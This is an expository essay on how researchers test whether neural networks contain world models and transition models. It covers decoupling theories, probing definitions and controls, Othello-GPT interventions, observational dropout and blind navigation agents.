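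An agent can use memory to avoid a crate it no longer sees, as long as the crate stays put. If probing shows that a network still encodes an object after the object has gone out of view, that is evidence of memory, but it isn't enough to show that the network has a model that predicts the effects of actions.

A signal that changes with imagined commands may still be too simple to count as a model of the corridor. In the worked example, a counter that adds up commands would give the same answers as the emulator. But if a wall stood at 3.5 metres, the counter would still give 4.0 after two forward commands, while an emulator that took account of the wall would give 3.5. A good test therefore uses cases where the effect of a command depends on the state.

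An emulator can be built in more than one way, and its design affects how it handles unfamiliar states. Grush says it might be a large lookup table of commands and their observed results, which returns the result of the closest match. Or it might be what he calls an articulated model, with a separate component for each important variable, such as elbow angle or muscle tension, and connections that mirror how those variables affect one another. Either kind can run without sensory input and help control a movement. But in unfamiliar states, the lookup table, like a replay buffer, can only return results that were already observed, while an articulated model can combine familiar variables in a new way.

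### Weak and strong decoupling

Gładziejewski defines two degrees of decoupling by asking which parts of a system have a causal connection to the represented object.

A representation is weakly decouplable if and only if it can guide action while neither its vehicle nor its consumer is causally connected to the object it represents.

A representation is strongly decouplable if and only if it can guide action while the object it represents has no causal connection to any part of the system, including the vehicle and the consumer.

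The car with the groove is his example of weak decoupling, since the track acts on neither the groove nor the steering wheel. But the groove is useful only while the car is driving on the track, so the car as a whole is in contact with the track, which the groove represents.

Gładziejewski illustrates strong decoupling by adding a miniature copy of the car, which runs on miniature tracks inside the full-sized car. The miniature tracks can have different shapes, and the miniature car can have different grooves. Before setting off, the full-sized car generates small grooves at random, tries each on a miniature S-shaped track, and uses the most successful one as the template for its own groove. It has then selected among possible drives before making any of them, and the real track need not affect it in the meantime.

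The two mechanisms differ in which unobserved states they can deal with:

| Unobserved state | Car with a groove | Car with a miniature |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden now | Yes. The groove steers the car round bends that its steering mechanism can't sense. | Yes. The car can prepare for a track that is out of reach, if it has a miniature of the right shape. |
| In the future | No. The later part of the groove has no effect until the rudder gets there. | Yes. The miniature completes the course before the car starts. |
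| Considered and rejected | No. The car has one groove and compares nothing. | Yes. The car tries out unsuccessful grooves in miniature and never drives with them. |
| Never met before | Only if the groove happens to fit the new track. | Possibly. The miniature can run on a new shape, but its result may be wrong. |

These answers depend on the mechanisms as well as the definitions. Read literally, the definition of strong decoupling also covers a lasting trace of a crate, because the trace can make the robot turn left when the crate no longer affects the robot. Gładziejewski's other conditions, such as structural resemblance, would probably exclude a trace held in a single unit. But a detailed stored map of the corridors could meet all of his conditions without predicting the result of pushing anything. Unlike the trace and the map, the miniature car has a part that gives different results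 for different actions. Planning depends on this part, and a system can be strongly decoupled without it.

In the original story about the robot, the crate covers a lamp and makes the junction dim. The crate therefore affects the robot's camera even when the crate is out of view, so the robot as a whole is not causally disconnected from it. Weak decoupling is still possible if neither the signal for the crate nor the consumer of that signal depends on the light. To test for strong decoupling, an experimenter would have to remove the crate's effect on the light, or have the robot choose its route before it got near the junction.

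### What decoupling leaves unclear

Gładziejewski acknowledges the philosopher Anthony Chemero's complaint that the notion of decoupling is unclear and open to several interpretations. For example, a review of Mark Rowlands's *Body Language* describes decoupling from an action, from its target, or from the current context. If a robot stands still in front of a crate and imagines driving, its representation is decoupled from action but not from the crate. If it drives toward a crate it can't see, its representation is decoupled from the crate instead.

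Gładziejewski's definitions answer part of the complaint by stating which things must lack a causal connection, but they don't specify whether past connections count. If past connections counted, no memory could be decoupled, because an agent remembers an object only if the object once affected it. It makes more sense to count only connections that exist while the representation is guiding action.

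The lack of a causal connection between a signal and a future event is no evidence that the signal represents the event, because an event that hasn't happened yet can't have caused any present signal. For example, a robot that turns left out of habit in dim light may avoid a collision by doing so. Its dim-light signal has no causal connection to the avoided collision, but it doesn't follow that the signal represents the collision. The same applies to states that the agent considers and rejects. In both cases, the evidence has to come from whether the signal changes with the action under consideration and whether the agent's choice depends on that change.

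### Chemero's dynamical alternative

Chemero also makes the more radical claim that the brain doesn't internally represent states of the world at all, as summarised in *Chemero (2009), Chapter 3* (2011), a blog post about his book. According to the post, cognitive scientists generally just assume that representations exist because they think the senses provide too little information, which may not be true. Dynamical models offer a different kind of explanation, describing how quantities in the brain, body and surroundings change one another over time. The book includes a dynamical explanation of a representation-hungry task, according to *Chemero (2009), Chapter 2* (2011), from the same blog. If such explanations succeed, an object's absence doesn't prove that something inside the agent stands in for it.

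Degenaar and Myin (2014), in *Representation-hunger reconsidered*, also doubt that the ability to think about absent things is enough to show that representations are involved. They argue that whether thinking about absent and abstract things requires representations depends on whether more basic forms of cognition require them. Someone who explains perception and movement without representations therefore has no special reason to introduce them for imagination.

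*Computational Thinkers* considers the objection that an emulator is just another dynamical system, so calling its states representations adds nothing. In some simple demonstrations, one unit of an emulator tracks changes in elbow angle. The slides argue that knowing this explains why the unit has its connections. It also shows what else could do the same job, such as a population of units or a lookup table, and leads researchers to ask which other circuits need information about the elbow.

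Chemero distinguishes whether representations exist from whether the best explanations refer to them. Gładziejewski rejects the distinction because he thinks a good explanation of a mechanism has to describe the mechanism's real parts. But representational and dynamical descriptions need not conflict. The prediction step in the worked example is an equation for how a quantity changes over time, so it is a small dynamical system. Clark notes that van Gelder himself allowed that internal representations might take the form of dynamical patterns.

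When the two sides agree about what happens inside an agent, their dispute is largely about what to call it. They would disagree about the facts if a dynamical model explained the robot's left turn without any internal quantity that tracked the imagined right turn. Such a robot would not be planning in the sense of comparing predicted consequences, however well it handled hidden crates.

### Whether weak decoupling admits too much

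Weak decoupling is easy to achieve. Suppose a robot stores the sequence "forward, forward, left, forward" and carries it out with its sensors off. The sequence guides the robot through the building even though neither the sequence nor the part that executes it is in causal contact with the building. One could also describe the groove as a list of steering commands in the form of a curve. If weak decoupling were enough to make something a world model, any fixed routine that suited its surroundings might count as one.

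Gładziejewski can reply that he treats weak decoupling as a minimum and that his other conditions also apply. The simple groove car can't detect that its groove is wrong, so it doesn't meet all four. This reply rules out the simplest routines, but a memorised sequence that stopped after several collisions would be harder to exclude.

Clark would probably accept some of these cases as representations. He describes a robot whose knowledge of a location is a routine that moves it there from its present position. The robot's map is also its controller, so it doesn't need a separate system to read the map and plan a route. Clark calls such representations action-oriented and contrasts them with action-neutral ones, which are more flexible but require extra computation to turn into behaviour. An agent can therefore represent its surroundings in a way that makes planning unnecessary. Evidence of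 weak decoupling may support the claim that such an agent represents its surroundings, but it can't show that the agent compares possible routes.

### Models that work only during perception and movement

Requiring strong decoupling might exclude too much. An emulator that helped with reaching but always ran slightly ahead of the arm, and could never run by itself, would fail the requirement. *Computational Thinkers* raises this possibility, citing the philosopher Michael Wheeler, and concedes that such a system might still use representations. Anyone who claims that it does would have to show that its states stand in for something and don't merely carry information about it. The slides place the more interesting boundary where a system can disconnect the emulator and use it for imagery and planning. Grush drew a similar line in 1997, when he described cognitive agents as those that can couple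 either to the real environment or to a model of it, to work out what would happen if they acted.

Gładziejewski's account doesn't exclude these emulators, because it requires only weak decoupling. He likewise considers the brain's model in predictive coding at least weakly decouplable, because its predictions come before the sensory input they predict. He adds that the model may be strongly decouplable too, because the theory explains imagery as sensory signals that the model generates.

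An emulator that works only during movement predicts only the immediate result of a command the agent has already issued. It may well contain an accurate transition model, so its lack of strong decoupling doesn't show that there is no model. But the agent can't use it to compare turning left with turning right before moving, as planning requires.

### An ability that an agent may never use

Gładziejewski requires only that a representation can guide action in a decoupled way, not that it ever does. This seems right for maps. A map that stays in a drawer is still a map, and so is one that its owner consults only while walking along the roads it shows. But it is hard to decide what counts as being able to guide action this way when a representation has never done so.

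On one reading, only the component needs to be able to work without sensory input. Any working Kalman filter would seem to qualify, because it would go on producing estimates from the commands if an experimenter blocked its sensory input. On another reading, the agent itself must be able to ignore its senses, hold back its movements and let the resulting estimates affect what it does next. Mel's robot could block its visual input and switch off its walking. An agent whose emulator always runs just ahead of its movements can't do this, even though an experimenter could operate its emulator in the same way. Gładziejewski's definitions refer to a representation's function of guiding action, which fits the second reading better, but they don't specify what kind of possibility he means.

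A researcher can test for an ability that an agent has never used by creating the conditions for it, just as putting sugar in water tests whether it is soluble. But if the researcher supplies the imagined commands and also reads out the predictions, the test shows only that the world model can produce those predictions, not that the agent would have produced them itself or acted on them.

Even a robot that can simulate both corridors by itself might sometimes turn left out of habit instead.

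## Finding a network's model of the current state

Before a robot can simulate a drive down the right-hand corridor, it needs an internal record of where it and the crate are. Li and colleagues define such a record in a way that researchers can check piece by piece. Their definition applies even to networks that nobody designed to have a world model.

### The definition

A network is a function f from a space of possible inputs, X, to a space of possible outputs, Y. The delivery robot's network turns a camera image into a motor command. The inputs come from the world, W, through an observation function α, which for the robot is the camera.

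To look inside the network, a researcher cuts it at some layer. If Z is the space of possible activations at that layer, the network splits into two parts:

f = f₂ ∘ f₁.

The circle means that the function on the right goes first, so f₁ turns the image into activations, and then f₂ turns the activations into a motor command.

Let M be a space of simplified descriptions of the world, such as floor plans that mark the robot and the crate. A modelling function φ₁ takes the real building to its floor plan. Another function, g, takes the activations to a floor plan, and in practice g is a probe. The layer contains the world model M if

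φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α.

Drawing the plan directly from the building gives the same result as photographing the building, running the photograph through the first part of the network, and reading the plan off the activations.

The equation is meaningless if g can be any function, because a researcher could use a second large network as g, have it compute the floor plan, and credit the first network with the result. Li and colleagues therefore require g to come from a class of simple functions chosen in advance, such as linear functions, functions that read a single neuron, or very small networks. They want φ₁ to be simple too, but this is harder to define because nobody can write the real world as a mathematical object. They suggest using descriptions that a person could understand, which they admit is vague. They also expect real networks to satisfy the equation only approximately.

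In the sentiment neuron example, the world is the reviewers and their feelings, the input is the text so far, and the output is the next character. M is the writer's sentiment, φ₁ is a human reader's judgment of it, and g reads the activation of one neuron.

### When a match means little

A network can satisfy this equation for uninteresting reasons, so Li and colleagues add three conditions. The first is that the network must have *learned* the world model, which means that the input doesn't already contain it in simple form. There must be no simple function h on the inputs such that

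h = g ∘ f₁.

The test requires that no equally simple probe can get the same floor plan from the raw image. The dim-light robot fails because average brightness is a linear function of the pixels, so if a crate always dims the junction, a linear probe can detect the crate from the photograph alone. Finding the same information in the activations wouldn't show that the network had learned anything about crates. The sentiment neuron does better on this test, since you can't tell how a reviewer feels from any single character of the review.

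Counts of how often words occur near each other in text give a rough linear model of facts such as which capital belongs to which country. Li and colleagues therefore warn that linear maps of the world's places inside language models may not be learned in their sense. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, checked how much of one such result the spelling of place names could explain. Fragments of two to four letters predicted the coordinates of places around the world with an R² of 0.61, where 1 is perfect prediction. The published probes scored 0.88 and 0.91 on two sizes of the language model Llama 2. For places in New York City, spelling scored 0.33 and the probes scored 0.22 and 0.36, so the city result is weak evidence of a learned map. The worldwide result is stronger evidence because the probes beat spelling, though Garg's baseline didn't include word counts from a large body of text.

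The second condition is that the model be *emergent*, meaning that the output doesn't contain it in simple form either. There must be no simple function k on the outputs such that

k ∘ f₂ = g.

A network trained to classify sentiment will have information about sentiment in its later layers. Similarly, if the robot turns left exactly when a crate blocks the right-hand corridor, its motor command indicates whether the crate is there. A probe that seems to detect the crate may be detecting a turn the network has already selected.

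The third condition is that the model be *causal*. In the strictest version, the model determines the whole output, so that f₂ = φ₂ ∘ g for some function φ₂ from floor plans to motor commands. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone will find a model this complete in a system like ChatGPT. Their weaker version concerns one aspect of the output, which a function q picks out:

q ∘ f₂ = φ₂ ∘ g.

For the sentiment neuron, q is a human judgment of whether the generated text is positive. The equation means that the neuron's value correctly predicts this judgment. The aspect must also vary between inputs, because otherwise a constant prediction would always be right.

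On ordinary inputs, the equation could hold only because the neuron and the tone of the output both depend on some other part of the network. The researchers therefore fixed the neuron at zero or one, whatever the preceding text. Li and colleagues also recommend testing the equation on activations that no ordinary input produces. They mention one paper that questions the neuron's role in prediction, but they find its results unclear.

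The dim-light signal could pass this test even though it isn't learned, and a learned, emergent map could fail it if the rest of the network doesn't use the map.

### What a window of observations already contains

The condition that a model be learned is easy to misapply when the state is hidden. Suppose a crate rolls on a trolley at a constant speed, and a sensor reports only the crate's position. No single reading contains the speed, but readings of 2.0 and 2.5 metres, taken one second apart, give a speed of 0.5 metres per second. Since this calculation only subtracts the first reading from the second, which is a linear operation, a linear probe could recover the speed from a layer that merely copied both readings.

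The mathematician Floris Takens proved a much more general result. Suppose n numbers describe the state, and a smooth function F gives the next state from the current one. An observer receives only a single number, α(s), from each state s. The theorem concerns windows of 2n + 1 consecutive readings:

(α(s), α(F(s)), …, α(F²ⁿ(s))).

Here F²ⁿ means applying F 2n times. Under mild conditions, the original states and these windows correspond one to one, and the correspondence is smooth in both directions (a diffeomorphism). For a state with two numbers, such as position and speed, five readings are enough.

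Li and colleagues imagine a network trained to predict the next reading in such a sequence. The input probably already contains a smooth copy of the whole hidden system, so a researcher who found that copy in the network's activations would not have shown that the network reconstructed a world it never observed.

Probing for a hidden state can still be informative, because the theorem guarantees only that the window contains the information, not that a linear probe can extract it. If the relationship between the window and the state is highly nonlinear, a network that makes the state linearly readable has done a substantial part of the computation. The fair baseline is the same kind of probe applied to the whole window. If the robot has a memory, that window includes everything it has observed so far, and comparing the network's activations with the current camera image alone would overstate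 what the network has computed. The window should presumably also include the robot's own commands, because the theorem concerns a system that runs without outside intervention.

### Control tasks

A probe can also learn to compute a property itself rather than read it from the network. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect this in language research, where a typical probe predicts a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. In a control task, the researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, keeps that label for every occurrence of the word, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by memorising them.

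Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity. A large probe that scored 97 per cent on parts of speech and 92 per cent on random labels would have a selectivity of 5 points. A smaller probe that scored 95 and 70 per cent would have a selectivity of 25 points. The smaller probe would give better evidence about the network, even though it is slightly less accurate at labelling parts of speech.

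Li and colleagues adapt the idea by randomising the network instead of the labels. They replace f₁ with a random function from inputs to activations and look for a simple probe g′ such that

g′ ∘ f_random = g ∘ f₁.

If a probe can recover the same floor plan from a network with random weights, training isn't what made the floor plan recoverable. Using a random network with layers of the same size also gives both probes the same number of parameters. A linear probe on the image itself would have far more, since an image may have a million pixels while a layer has only a few hundred units.

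### A network that receives moves and never a board

The best-known test of these ideas is Othello-GPT, a network of the kind used for language models. Kenneth Li, the first author of the 2025 definition, and other colleagues trained it to continue games of Othello (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022, *Emergent World Representations*). In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour.

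The network received each game as a list of moves, each named by its square, such as "D3", and had to predict the next move. It had eight layers, used 512 numbers to represent each move in the list, and started from random weights. Its input did not indicate that the 60 possible tokens stood for squares, that D3 was next to D4, or that discs existed. One version trained on four-fifths of a set of about 140,000 championship games, with the rest held back for validation. Another trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, from which it could learn the rules but not strategy.

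The version trained on random games ranked an illegal move first only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 5.17 per cent for the version trained on championship games and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. To check whether the network was relying on memorised games, the researchers trained another copy on games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate on ordinary games was still only 0.02 per cent.

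In terms of the definition, the moves are the input, the board is the world model, and the probe g classifies each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, with an error rate of 20.4 per cent at best, compared with 26.7 per cent on a randomly initialised network. Small two-layer probes reduced the error to 1.7 per cent on the trained network but never got below 25.4 per cent on the random one.

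This comparison partly answers the concern, repeated in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), that a nonlinear probe might compute the board rather than read it from the network. The probe couldn't compute the board from a random network's representation of the moves. However, the trained network might still have represented the moves in a more convenient form, with the probe computing the last steps.

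### Setting up boards that no game can reach

The interventions provide stronger evidence. Li, Hopkins and colleagues took a partial game, chose a disc and changed the activations until the probe reported the other colour. They repeatedly adjusted the activations x by

x′ = x − α · ∂L/∂x,

where L measures how far the probe's reading is from the desired board and α is now the size of each step. This is the usual method for training a network, except that it alters the activations and leaves the weights alone. Editing a single layer was less effective, because later layers also draw on unedited activations from earlier moves and partly restore the true board. So the researchers edited one layer after another, from the middle of the network to the end.

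The researchers then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. If that board allowed N moves, they took the network's N most probable moves and counted each illegal move and each missing legal move as an error. Across 1,000 boards that legal play could produce, the average was 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 without the edit. Each illegal move in the list displaces a legal one and so counts as two errors, which means 0.12 is about one wrong move in every 17 boards.

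Another 1,000 cases used edited boards that no legal game can reach. The average was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit. No amount of training could have included these unobserved states, so a stored table that linked whole boards to their legal moves would have no entry for them. The results therefore count strongly against the idea that the network recognises a board and recalls what to do.

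They also come close to the test that Gładziejewski's account suggests for a map. The edited network's predictions fit a board that doesn't exist and would be correct if the real board changed to match it.

However, a network that had learned each line of discs separately could also pass this test. Whether a move is legal depends only on the straight lines of discs leading out from its square. Every one of those lines can be ordinary even when the board as a whole is impossible, and 20 million random games probably contained most such lines many times. The experiment also doesn't show that Othello-GPT would ever represent an impossible board on its own, because the researchers put those boards into the network.

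To see which squares mattered for a prediction, they changed the encoded disc on each square in turn and recorded how much the probability of the predicted move fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares with a large effect were almost always those that made the move legal. The network trained on championship games also depended on many other squares, as one would expect, because it had learned from experts trying to win.

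### Mine and yours instead of black and white

The linear probes had failed because they were trained on the wrong description of the board. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the same network to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", from the point of view of the player to move. These probes reached 99.6 per cent accuracy, while linear probes for black and white stayed at about 75 per cent.

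Simple arithmetic explains the difference. Let m be +1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let p be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc's colour is then c = p × m, where +1 means black. A linear probe can only add up weighted activations, and no weighted sum of p and m equals their product for all four combinations. Probing for colour and probing for mine or yours can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether a network has a linear world model, even though the two descriptions contain the same information once we know whose turn it is. A failed probe is thus weak evidence that a model is missing.

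The linear description also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues turned one of the opponent's discs into the player's own by adding a multiple of the "mine" direction to the activations. This edit averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without an edit. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc, with 0.02 errors. A single addition worked as well as the earlier method's repeated adjustments, and because it used no complicated probe, such a probe could not have supplied the board information.

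Garg reassessed these probes by asking how much of the board one can predict without working out which discs change colour. The baseline, which Garg calls a floor, recorded who had placed a disc on each square and how recently, but it never changed a disc's colour. It got 80 per cent of squares right. Garg then measured what share of the remaining gap a probe closes:

U = (probe accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

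The ceiling is 1 because the moves completely determine the board. The linear probe for black and white scored 0.74, which is below the floor, so knowing who placed each disc is enough to explain its accuracy. The nonlinear probe scored 0.89, closing 45 per cent of the gap between floor and ceiling. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" scored 0.99 and closed 92 per cent, so the network must encode most of the effects of captures. Garg trained the probes on fewer positions than the original researchers did, which probably lowered the scores. A baseline that roughly accounted for captures would raise the floor.

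The board doesn't explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move, the network often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so simpler clues may be enough to predict them. Editing the board still changed the predictions in these positions, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988. The board is therefore a causal world model, but the network seems to use other methods alongside it.

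### A board made of local rules

Othello-GPT contains an accurate board, but it can't compute the board for a whole game by starting from the opening position and applying each move in turn, as a person would. Nanda and colleagues point out that this would take about as many layers as there are moves, up to 60, and the network has eight.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), an interim report, proposes that the network works out the board state by combining many small rules. For example, when a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, one rule pushes the encoded state of B4, C4 and D4 toward "theirs". This rule is sometimes wrong, such as when the disc on B4 is "mine", and later layers correct the result. The network's internal board often changes back and forth between layers, as one would expect if many fallible rules were being added up.

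The network seems to use similar rules to predict legal moves. Othello has 1,036 line patterns that can make a move legal, and single neurons in the fifth to seventh of the network's eight layers detected about three quarters of them almost perfectly. Switching off one of these neurons lowered the probability of the corresponding move by only 1.5 per cent on average, so the prediction doesn't depend much on any single neuron. The report's results don't rule out that the network also contains one short general procedure.

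In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict each neuron's activity. The trees predicted activity well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer. Replacing such neurons with their trees across several layers left the network's accuracy high, while deleting the neurons sharply reduced it.

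They also switched off the neurons for one pattern that makes a move legal. Outside the centre of the board, that move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34 per cent of positions where this pattern made it legal, and in 8 per cent of positions where a different pattern did. The rules therefore affect the moves they describe, but in most positions something else kept the probability from falling that far.

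Other work suggests that local rules are only part of the answer. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* describes a rough mechanism that copies each disc's colour from earlier moves. It also reports that one specific set of rules by which neurons might compute captures was wrong when tested, which is mild evidence against the local-rules account. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that they learned very similar features of the board, so the original result is unlikely to be a quirk of one network. However, similar features can come from quite different computations.

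Under the 2025 definition, a board assembled from local rules is as much a world model as one computed by a general procedure, because the definition covers what one can read from the activations and what they affect, not how f₁ produced them. But how f₁ produces the board matters in unfamiliar states. A network that had learned the capture rule separately for each line would probably fail on a line missing from its training data, while a network with one general rule could apply it there. Excluding the C5 opening didn't test this, because the other openings lead to many of the same lines later in the game.

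### The missing condition for actions

Li and colleagues describe a world model as a "homomorphic image" of the world, a simplified copy that preserves some structure. Their definition doesn't require the copy to preserve the effects of actions, which a planner needs, because they leave actions to future work.

Let T(s, a) be the state that follows when an agent takes action a in state s, and let T_M be a transition model that works on floor plans instead of real buildings. The extra condition is

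φ₁(T(s, a)) = T_M(φ₁(s), a).

On the left, the robot acts and someone then draws the new plan. On the right, someone draws the present plan and T_M predicts how the action will change it. Encoding and then predicting must give the same result as letting the world change and then encoding. When actions have uncertain results, the probabilities must match:

P_M(m′ | φ₁(s), a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a), with the sum running over all states s′ whose plan is m′.

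Reinforcement learning researchers call a map with this property a homomorphism of Markov decision processes. Balaraman Ravindran and Andrew Barto developed the idea in the early 2000s to shrink large decision problems. Their version also requires rewards to match. Without a requirement like this, a blank plan that never changes would satisfy the condition.

A floor plan can show the present accurately and still omit information needed to predict what happens next. Suppose one crate has wheels and another is bolted to the floor, but the plan shows each as a plain square. If the robot pushes them, only the crate with wheels moves. T_M receives the same plan and the same action in both cases, so it can't predict both results correctly unless the plan also marks which crates can move. A probe for a crate's position wouldn't reveal this omission, because the plan shows the position correctly.

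A researcher could fit T_M to pairs of plans read from a robot's activations before and after many actions. T_M would then make predictions that the robot itself might not make, as in the proofs that recover an environment's dynamics from an agent's policy. To show that the network itself has a transition model, the researcher would have to find a computation inside it that takes an encoded state and a possible action and produces the encoded next state.

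Othello-GPT has part of what planning about unobserved states requires. Nanda and colleagues could identify which discs the latest move had captured, and editing that feature changed the predicted moves. But that move was already in the input. A planner would also have to encode the board that would follow from a move not yet made. A first test would be to edit a disc in the network's encoded board, add a move to the input that should capture that disc, and check whether the network's next board follows from the edited one. Even success would show only that the network updates its board correctly after receiving a move. Comparing possible moves would not have improved its predictions in training, because the games were random and every legal move was equally likely to come next.

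## Running a learned model with its observations cut off

Othello-GPT updates its internal representation of the board only when a new move appears in its input. To test whether an agent can predict where an action would lead before anyone takes it, a researcher can cut off the agent's observations, feed in a possible action and examine the resulting internal state.

### The procedure

The researcher lets the agent observe its surroundings up to some moment, records its internal state z₀, and then stops all further observations. After that, the researcher feeds in a sequence of candidate actions a₁, a₂, …, aₖ. At each step the network computes

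zᵢ = F(zᵢ₋₁, aᵢ),

where F is the suspected transition model. Researchers call the resulting sequence of predicted states a rollout.

The researcher also carries out the same actions in a copy of the environment that starts from the same true state, and measures

error = d(g(zₖ), φ₁(sₖ)).

Here sₖ is the state the actions actually lead to. As in Li and colleagues' definition, φ₁ produces a floor plan from the state, the probe g produces one from the activations, and d is the distance between the two plans. The researcher can restart the copy at will, so this comparison works even for actions that the agent rejects.

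In the corridor from the emulator example, the robot starts at 2.0 metres and the wall is at 3.5. Two forward commands take the robot to 3.5 metres, and two backward commands take it to 0.0. A model that only repeats the last position is therefore off by 1.5 and 2.0 metres, and a counter that adds up commands is off by 0.5 and 0. Only a transition model that includes the wall predicts both final positions correctly.

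A small prediction error shows that the network can predict, but not that the agent acts on its predictions. To test this, the researcher changes the predicted result of one option, leaves the last observation and the other predictions alone, and checks whether the agent's choice changes to match.

To interpret the result, a researcher has to identify the vehicle, the consumer and the severed connection. In the robot, the vehicle is the predicted state zₖ, the consumer is whatever compares the predicted states and picks a turn, and the severed connection runs from the building through the sensors to zₖ. Blocking the sensors for the whole robot tests for strong decoupling, while blocking them only for the vehicle and its consumer tests for weak decoupling. The method of blocking also matters, because a network that has never received a blank image may respond oddly to one.

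### A predictor that nobody trained to predict

Engineers usually train a transition model by penalising its prediction errors. Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019), in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, tested whether one would arise in an agent that they rewarded only for doing its task. At each step the agent received

- the real observation, with probability p, or
- M(o, a), with probability 1 − p,

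where M is a network inside the agent, o is the agent's previous observation (real or generated) and a is the action it has just taken. Freeman and colleagues call this method observational dropout, and p the peek probability. The policy had no way of telling whether an observation was real. They trained M and the policy together to earn as much reward as possible, and nothing in the training rewarded M for matching the real observation.

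In one task, the agent had to move a cart back and forth to swing a hanging pole upright and then balance it. It still solved the task when it saw only a tenth of the frames, and it solved it about half the time when it saw a twentieth. When a frame is hidden, the policy's only input is the observation M generates, so it must use whatever M produces. The generated observation is the vehicle, the policy is the consumer, and the severed connection is the real observation for that step.

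However, M's output might be a code that the policy had learned to read rather than a prediction, much as a network with memory passes its own hidden state forward. Freeman and colleagues raise this possibility and say that they usually kept the policy too small for this. They also trained new policies from scratch entirely inside M and then ran them on the real cart. Some of these policies swung the real pole up and balanced it for a short time. This worked best when M came from an agent with a peek probability of about 3 to 5 per cent. Agents that saw much more didn't need M, and their M never learned how the pole moves.

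A new policy can learn to swing a pole inside M only if M responds to the policy's actions somewhat as the real cart would, so M contained a rough transition model. In one case, the pole inside M wrongly balanced at a slant, and the policy trained there could keep the real pole up for only a while. M produced better policies than a model of the same size trained explicitly to predict the next observation, but not better ones than such a model ten times as wide.

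Success on the real cart is still weak evidence that a model is accurate. For the task of balancing a pole that starts upright, which is easier than swinging it up, Freeman and colleagues picked the pole's dynamics at random and worked out a controller that would stabilise them. For a wide range of random dynamics, the controller derived from them also stabilised the real pole. Checking a model's accuracy therefore requires comparing its predictions directly with the true states.

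The researchers made that comparison in a grid world where the agent collects apples and avoids fires, using two designs for M. The first was a convolutional network, which applies the same small computation at every position on the grid. A typical one learned to shift the view correctly only when the agent moved down or to the right. The second, a fully connected network, earned somewhat less reward, and its outputs bore no recognisable relation to the next view. The policy had apparently learned to use these outputs as a code. An agent can therefore earn nearly as much reward with a model whose outputs no one else would recognise as predictions.

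The original agents also never used M to compare actions. They gave it only the action they had just taken, so M filled in the current hidden state. The researchers added the step of trying other actions inside M.

### Maps in the memory of blind navigators

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) withheld observations more severely in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*. They trained agents without vision, touch or hearing to reach a given point in digital replicas of real houses. The agents received only the goal's position and their own position and heading, all relative to the starting point. At each step an agent could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. The network's design included nothing resembling a map.

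The agent reached the goal 95.1 per cent of the time in houses it had never visited. Its path efficiency averaged 62.9 per cent, where a successful trip scores the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path taken, and a failure scores zero. A rule that heads for the goal and follows any wall it meets scored 46 per cent on efficiency, even though the researchers supplied the shorter way round each wall. Without memory, the agent almost never reached the goal.

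A blind agent can detect a wall only when it tries to move forward and its position doesn't change as expected. A linear probe on the agent's memory identified with 98 per cent accuracy whether its last action had ended in a collision. To test whether the memory held more than recent collisions, Wijmans and colleagues copied it into a second blind agent after the first had reached its goal. The second agent had the same design, and they had trained it separately to use such memories. They put it at the first agent's starting point and gave it the same goal.

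The recipient's path efficiency was 85.0 per cent, about 22 points higher than the navigator's. Not all of this gain came from the memory, partly because the researchers left out trips on which the navigator had failed. A fairer comparison is with recipients that started with a blank memory, or with the memory of an untrained network that the researchers had moved along the same path. The trained memory raised efficiency by 13 points over both. It helped just as much on the return trip, which a stored list of the navigator's moves would not explain.

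The recipient cut out the navigator's detours and sometimes crossed floor the navigator had never touched. On trips where the navigator had been less efficient than average, points on the recipient's path lay 0.32 metres on average from the navigator's path, and 0.55 metres on the return trip. Wijmans and colleagues interpret this as inference about unvisited space, for example when the recipient cuts across a room instead of following two of its walls. Some of this knowledge may have come from the recipient's own training, in which it had learned what houses are usually like.

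They also trained a decoder to draw a floor plan from the navigator's memory, covering the area within 2.5 metres of its path. The drawn and real plans overlapped by 32.5 per cent on average, compared with 12.5 per cent for plans drawn from an untrained network's memory. The decoder often placed a second wall opposite one that the navigator had followed, as in a corridor. The researchers acknowledge that placing this second wall also requires general knowledge about buildings, which the decoder could have supplied.

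The researchers trained the recipient to read the memory, so the transplant shows that another agent can use what the navigator stored, but not that the navigator used it. In a different experiment, they erased everything from the navigator's memory except the last k steps. Its performance kept improving until k reached about 1,000 steps, or 89 metres of travel. The navigator therefore relied on information from hundreds of steps earlier, though this doesn't show that the information took the form of a map.

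The experiment closest to a complete cut-off replaced the recipient's position and heading readings with zeros during both training and testing. The recipient had only the transplanted memory and its own previous action to go on, yet it often completed trips of up to 5 metres. To do so, it had to track its position from its own moves and allow for collisions. The vehicle is the transplanted memory, the consumer is the recipient's policy, and the severed connection is the stream of position and heading readings. But the recipient actually made these moves, and the experiment didn't test whether it could imagine a route and reject it.

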